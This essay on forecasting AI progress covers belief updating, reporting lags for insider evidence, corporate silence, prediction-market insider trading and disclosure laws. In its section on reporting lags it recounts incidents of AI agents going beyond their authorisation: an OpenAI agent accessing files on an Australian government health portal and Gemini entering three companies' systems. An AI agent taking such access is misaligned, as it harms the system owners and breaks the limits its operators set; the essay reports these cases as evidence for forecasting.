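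None of this shows whether the panel moved in the right direction or far enough. A rise of 0.20 is correct if the evidence is about 1.16 times as probable at each level as at the level below, and a rise of 0.39 is correct if that ratio is about 1.34. A critic who thinks the experts reacted too slowly should state the ratio they would assign to the news of those nine months. A long run of further rises would make slow updating more plausible, but the panelists all read the same news, so several hundred forecasts rising together don't count as several hundred independent tests.

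The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also revised its forecasts in 2026. It forecasts when AI will reach certain capabilities, and revised dates are harder to interpret because they move even when nothing happens. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 10% chance in each year from 2027 to 2036, which makes her average date the end of 2031. If 2027 passes without the event, nine years remain and her average moves half a year later, although she has learned nothing about the pace of AI. If she leaves the date unchanged, she is in effect forecasting faster progress than before.

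A group that forecasts with a mathematical model can also change its forecast date by correcting the model. Running the old model on the new data would show how much of a revision came from events. Without the full distribution, we can't say whether a date has moved too much. For example, if a forecaster gives a 5% chance to the event being a thousand years away, changing that 5% by one point moves her average date by about ten years. A single revision from AI Futures can show what its forecasters now believe and, if they explain it, why, but not that they were careless before or will revise in the same direction next time.

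### Weak signals and strong ones

Nobody knows the correct likelihoods in real forecasting, so experimenters use cards. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks with equal probability. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades, in known proportions. Participants saw the suit of one card and stated the probability of each deck. If diamonds make up 55% of the first deck and 45% of the second, the correct probability of the first deck after seeing a diamond is 55%.

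People overreacted when the right answer was below about 64% and underreacted when it was above. The curve fitted to their answers gives 56.5% when the right answer is 55%, and 83% when it is 90%. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. When they could buy cards, they bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. Practice reduced both errors.

People judge evidence correctly when the right answer is 64%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The report on working hours is close to that strength, since it is 1.9 times as probable if AI is heading for level 9 or higher as it is otherwise. Most news about AI is far weaker. On the fitted curve, people would treat a ratio of 1.1 as 1.16. This error hardly matters once, but ten independent items of this strength should raise the probability of level 9 or higher from 35% to 58%, and someone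 who overreacts to each in turn would reach 70%.

Participants put less weight on three cards shown together than on a single, equally informative card. Reading ten items at one sitting might therefore change a forecast less than reading them over ten weeks. The card comparison is less certain because everyone saw the single cards first.

Card decks are very different from AI forecasting, but Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in sports betting and in options on American shares. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and daily news was barely informative, and generally too little near the end. The deadline for the TRS question is 2040, so overreaction may be the greater danger for now.

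### Are small updates better?

Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 forecasters, who answered an average of 113 questions each. The researchers grouped them by how often and by how much they changed their forecasts, then measured their accuracy on other questions.

| | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 0.292 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.394 |
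| Large, infrequent changes | 0.432 |

The dividing line between small and large updates was 19 percentage points, so a "small" update could still be sizable. Forecasters who more often returned to a question and re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate.

Moving less would not help everyone. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated people's final forecasts as if every change had been 30% smaller, accuracy got worse by up to 4%. Making the changes 20 to 30% larger improved it by 0.3%. People who made small changes did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. People who frequently updated started out no better than others but improved as they took in more information.

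An hour of randomly assigned training made people's changes to their probabilities 12% smaller and their forecasts more accurate. The training taught them to start from historical frequencies and combine several sources, but did not include advice to make smaller changes. Smaller changes accounted for an estimated 29% of the improvement in accuracy.

The simulation suggests slight underreaction, while the excess movement in the same tournament suggests overreaction. Both can be true, because someone who goes from 40% to 60%, back to 45% and then to 55% has moved a lot, but her final forecast may still be too low. The tournament questions typically lasted about three months and concerned politics, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are common. AI may be such a field. A forecaster who has trained herself to move in small steps will be too slow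 when decisive evidence arrives.

### A routine for slow evidence

A forecaster can guard against most of these errors with a written record.

1. **List the evidence in advance.** Choose a few reports or events that could appear before the next review, and write down how probable each is at every level. Calculate the forecast both with and without each one. If the results look absurd, fix the likelihoods now, before the news can influence them.
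2. **Group related items.** Put reports with a common source together, and judge each later one given the earlier ones.
3. **Say when silence counts.** Beside each item, note the date by which it would probably be public if it had happened.
4. **Set review dates.** Every three months is probably enough for a forecast about 2040. Collect weak evidence between reviews without acting on it. Hold an extra review for anything at least three times as probable at one level as at the next.
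5. **Log the reason for every change.** Keep separate entries for new evidence, the passage of time, a corrected mistake and a different reading of the scale. Only the first two are responses to the world.
6. **Test the record.** After a few years, compare movement with uncertainty reduction across all the questions in the log, since a single question proves so little.

Unforeseen evidence will still arrive, and its likelihoods are easy to exaggerate in hindsight. The forecaster should write them down before reading other people's interpretations of the news, and ask how often something equally striking would have happened in a world heading for level 7.

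When FRI next asks the TRS question, it could show panelists their previous distributions after they have entered new ones, and ask anyone who has moved by more than a level to choose among the four reasons in step 5 of this routine. If most of them choose "a different reading of the scale", the definitions need more work before the next wave.

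## How should forecasters treat evidence that only insiders hold?

Staff at AI companies see test results, incidents and unreleased models before anyone else. The *reporting lag*, the time between an event and the public learning of it, was three months or more in several prominent cases in 2026. An outside forecaster has to allow for this lag, and can sometimes infer part of what insiders know from their forecasts, bets and silence.

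### How long did evidence stay private in 2026?

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent built by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The dates in the table come from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

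| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI finds out | mid-August | about 58 |
| OpenAI notifies the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 84 |
| The agency tells Australia's cyber security centre | 15 September | 89 |
| The prime minister tells the public | 23 September | 97 |

By its own account, OpenAI didn't know about the access for about the first 58 days, or 60% of the total lag. It then took almost four weeks to notify Australia, and the government took another 13 days to tell the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too.

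Two other cases had similar lags. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, and confirmation came in September, three to five months later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed incidents going back to April, so the oldest had stayed private for three to four months.

Results from unreleased models also have a lag, but outsiders can rarely measure it because companies needn't say when they first obtained a result they announce. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from an internal system that outside forecasters could not try.

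The known lags are probably shorter than the typical one, because the incidents with the longest lags are still secret. Suppose half of all incidents become public after three months and the other half after two years. Someone who reviews the year's incidents in December will find only the first kind and conclude that the lag is always three months, although the true average is 13.5 months. A fairer estimate would use only incidents from several years ago, because the slow reports have had time to arrive.

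### Putting the lag into the arithmetic

Take the forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance within five years, at a constant yearly rate. The chance that it happens in the first year is 6.9%. If half of such events become public by the end of the year, a silent year rules out only 3.4 of those 6.9 points, and her new forecast is

(30 − 3.4) ÷ (100 − 3.4) = 27.5%.

The 27.5% probability is the sum of a 3.6% chance that the event has already happened in secret and a 23.9% chance that it will happen in the next four years. With full disclosure, the probability would be 24.8%.

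The table continues the calculation on the assumption that the other half of each year's events become public by the end of the following year.

| Silent years | Forecast with full disclosure | Forecast with the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 22.1% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 3.6% |

The chance that the event has already happened in secret is 3.6% in every row of the last column, even at the deadline, when a forecaster who ignored the lag would write 0%.

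A lag of exactly 97 days, as in the Australian case, has less effect. If nothing has been reported by 31 December, then nothing happened before about 25 September, which lowers the forecast to 26.2%. But the lag matters a lot to someone who reviews her forecasts every three months, because a quarter without reports gives her evidence about the previous quarter and almost none about the quarter itself.

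Lags also matter more for capabilities than for impact. A company could keep a remarkable model private for a year, but nobody could hide an effect on society as large as electricity's. For the TRS question, insiders therefore see the early signs a few months sooner, which is a short time compared with the 14 years to the deadline. The same few months could decide a question about the best benchmark score by next December.

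### What can outsiders learn from other people's forecasts?

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people must make the same forecast if they start from the same probabilities, update by Bayes' rule and have *common knowledge* of each other's forecasts. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's forecast, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such people can reach agreement by taking turns announcing their forecasts, because each announcement reveals a little of what the speaker knows.

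Suppose nine situations, numbered 1 to 9, are equally likely, and a new model will pass some test only in situations 3 and 4. The true situation is 1. Anna knows only which of three groups it belongs to: 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben also knows only its group, but his groups are 1–4, 5–8 and 9 alone.

1. Anna says 1/3. Ben can rule out 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0, but he already knew that.
2. Ben says 1/2, because two of his four situations lead to a pass.
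3. Anna says 1/3 again. In situation 4, Ben's answer would have told her exactly where they were, and she would have said 100%. Ben can therefore rule out 4.
4. Ben says 1/3, and they agree.

Ben changed his mind because Anna repeated a number, without either of them mentioning any evidence.

People can agree without having pooled what they know. If Anna and Ben each toss a coin in private and forecast whether the two coins match, both will say 50% forever, although together they know the answer. Neyman devotes a chapter of his thesis to when agreement implies accuracy. Broadly, it does when the pieces of information are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Staff at two companies with similar models probably hold information of this kind.

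The least realistic assumption is that everyone starts from the same forecast. Suppose an insider has seen the result of a test that a model would pass with 60% probability if AI were heading for level 9 or higher, and with 20% probability otherwise. She now gives level 9 or higher about a 62% chance. The model must have passed if she started at 35%, as in the example distribution, and failed if she started at 76%. An outsider who sees only the 62% can't tell which happened, so outsiders learn much more from a change in an insider's forecast than from the forecast alone.

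LEAP could measure such changes because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Twenty of its experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people from industry, and these were rarely statistically significant. Company staff may know little that bears on the questions, or they may keep what they know out of their answers. FRI could publish how the staff's average forecast changes from year to year, although an average of 20 people would be noisy and their employers might object.

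### What does a company's silence mean?

A company can't easily lie about a result that outsiders can check, but it can say nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that silence shouldn't help it. Suppose each company's new model has a safety score between 0 and 100, every score is equally likely, and the company can prove the score by publishing the test. If outsiders assume that silent companies average 50, every company above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining silent companies then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This *unraveling* continues until outsiders assume the worst of any company that stays silent.

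Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling can stop early if outsiders aren't sure that the company has a result. Suppose they think there is a 75% chance that it ran the test. Some silent companies then have no result to hide, so outsiders judge silence less harshly. Companies that score below 33 then stay silent, and the rest publish. Outsiders expect a silent company to score 33 on average, and there is a 50% chance that it is hiding a poor result.

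A company with a good score might keep it private because publishing the details may show competitors what is possible or help attackers. Outsiders may also be unable to check a published score, which would make it weak evidence.

A further complication is that AI companies have more than one audience. A model that can do a month of research unaided would delight investors and alarm regulators. Forecasters therefore can't infer what a company is hiding by assuming the worst, because investors and regulators disagree about what the worst is.

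People also tend to infer too little from silence. In experiments that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, participants who could disclose a number often withheld low ones, and the people guessing the withheld numbers guessed too high.

Forecasters should give a company's silence the most weight when it omits a result it usually reports. If a company has reported the same ten benchmarks for every model and then leaves one out, it almost certainly has the score and could easily publish it, so the most likely explanation is that the score was disappointing. Forecasters can infer very little from a company's continued silence about a dangerous ability it has never reported on.

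### Knowledge and incentives

According to Murphy and colleagues, leaders of the top AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but most of LEAP's experts reject such early dates. The leaders have seen models that most of the panel hasn't. They also need to attract investors, customers and staff.

An outsider can weigh an insider's statement by asking how often the insider would make it if it were false. Suppose an executive would announce that superhuman AI is close 90% of the time if AI were heading for level 9 or higher, and 60% of the time if it weren't. The announcement is only 1.5 times as likely in the first case, so it raises the probability of level 9 or higher from 35% to 45%. An engineer with nothing to gain may know less than the executive, but if she would say the same thing 80% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, her statement would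 raise the probability from 35% to 81%.

Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight. A company gains little by admitting that its agents broke into somebody's computers, so such admissions are usually credible. Employees can have more to lose. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the researchers allegedly gave the information to an outside AI safety organisation. If an employee risks her job to warn the public, she very probably believes the warning, though she could still be mistaken. Whether or not these dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious, which would lengthen the lag before insiders' evidence becomes public.

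### Insiders on panels and in markets

LEAP lets panelists skip questions on which they hold inside information, and Murphy and colleagues say that several do. They mention this only to explain why some experts finish a survey suspiciously fast, and they don't report which questions people skipped. Skipping protects the panelist and her employer, but it removes the best-informed people from the average.

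Waivers are also evidence. If two of the 20 company employees usually waive a benchmark question and eight waive it one month, something has probably happened. FRI could publish the number of waivers per question, but companies might then forbid their staff to join. As a compromise, FRI could publish the numbers a year later.

Prediction markets can pay people for private knowledge. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company releases a certain model by December, and the market price is 20 cents. An employee who knows that the release is coming can make 80 cents on each contract she buys at that price. Her purchases push up the price, so everyone else learns that the release has become more likely. But her profit comes from people who didn't know, and they may stop trading. She might also be able to delay the release and profit by betting against it.

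Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee for trading on confidential information. Polymarket is a prediction market where people bet real money. The analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events in 60 accounts. In one case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser.

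In the most thoroughly documented case, prosecutors allege that a Google software engineer risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, May 2026). The confidential data showed which people Google's users had searched for most that year, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*, so it had nothing to do with AI progress. In September, the engineer asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

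Both cases suggest that secret trading is a poor substitute for disclosure. The bets on OpenAI's browser came only hours before the announcement. The engineer allegedly bet on a singer whom other traders still considered unlikely to make the list. A trader who wants to profit has an incentive to trade quietly so that the price doesn't move until she has finished buying.

Companies are starting to set rules on employees' use of prediction markets. Few of the more than 100 companies Semafor asked in early 2026 had explicit rules, though OpenAI was one of the exceptions, according to *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reports that Apple had restricted its employees' use of these markets by November.

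*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commodity Exchange Act covers event contracts on regulated exchanges in the United States. The Act's reach is still unsettled. In a case against a soldier who allegedly bet on American military action in Venezuela, the judge refused to dismiss the charges but left open whether his contracts were "swaps", as the commodities fraud charge requires. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explains that the answer depends on whether the event has potential financial, economic or commercial consequences. The release of a major AI model would probably meet that test more easily than a military raid.

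Regulators will also get better data. National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* describes a rule of 23 November 2026 from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the Act. The rule sets out how exchanges and brokers must report certain event contracts, and comes with a guidebook on information that identifies traders. Its requirements take effect in stages, some no earlier than July 2027.

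Forecasters should treat a sudden price change in a market on AI as a hint that someone may have inside information, and check whether public news explains it. As companies and regulators discourage insiders from trading, a steady price becomes weaker evidence that nothing has happened.

### Would disclosure laws and outside evaluators shorten the lag?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

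We can apply both time limits to the Australian case, although neither law would necessarily cover it. If OpenAI discovered the access on 15 August, a 15-day limit would have brought the notice forward by 11 days and a 72-hour limit by 23 days. Neither limit would have shortened the 58 days before OpenAI discovered the access. The reports also go to officials, who may not publish them, so forecasters can remain uninformed even after the government is told.

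Outside evaluators could shorten the earlier part of the lag. An evaluator with continuous access to a company's internal models and activity logs might have noticed the intrusion in June. She could also confirm results from unreleased models that outsiders can't test. But if a confidentiality agreement keeps her from publishing, forecasters still won't have the evidence. Her contract would have to let her publish within a fixed period, say 30 days of a finding, withholding only details that would help attackers.

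Suppose such measures raised the share of first-year events that become public by the end of the year from 50% to 90%. A year with no public report would then be stronger evidence against the event. It would lower the 30% forecast to 25.4%, and the chance that the event had already happened in secret would be 0.7% instead of 3.6%.

A law that requires incident reporting makes reports more common even if incidents aren't. If ten incidents happen every year and outsiders hear about five of them before the law and nine after it, reported incidents rise by 80%. A forecaster who overlooks the new law will think AI has become much more dangerous.

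### Time-stamps and scores

Late disclosure can overturn the resolution of a question. Suppose a survey had asked whether an AI agent would hack a government website by 30 June 2026. On 1 July the surveyor would have resolved it "No", and a forecaster who had said 2% would have had a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0008. In September the right answer turned out to be "Yes", which would have changed her score to 1.92. Surveyors should announce a deadline for late evidence and correct the scores if any arrives before it.

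A different problem is that insiders can score better just by learning the answer early. Suppose the question had run from July to the end of September, with a score for each day's forecast. An outsider says 20% until the news breaks on 23 September, then 100%. An OpenAI employee says 20% until she hears of the discovery on 15 August, then 100%. Their average Brier scores are 1.17 and 0.63 (lower is better), so she looks like a far better forecaster even though their judgment was identical.

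The surveyor might want to discard every forecast made after the event had secretly happened, but this would change what forecasters should report. Without the rule, the forecaster in the earlier example should say 27.5% after one silent year. With it, her best answer is 24.8%, because her forecast counts only if the event hasn't happened yet.

It is safer to keep every forecast and calculate two scores. The first covers the whole period and shows whose forecasts were most accurate, for whatever reason. The second compares skill, using only forecasts from people who declared they had no inside information. Of these, it includes only the forecasts in force on a date the surveyor fixed in advance, early enough that insiders are unlikely to know the answer. For both scores, the surveyor needs to record when each person forecast, when the event happened, when the first insiders learned of it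 and when the public did.

An insider who can't share her forecast now could submit it sealed. Her computer combines the forecast with a long random number and converts them into a short code called a *hash*, which FRI publishes with the date. The random number prevents readers from finding the forecast by trying every whole percentage until one matches. Once the news is out, she reveals the forecast and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that she hasn't changed her forecast. She would still need her employer's permission. Outsiders would learn nothing from a sealed forecast at the time, but after a few years they could see how much better insiders forecast and how much weight to give them.
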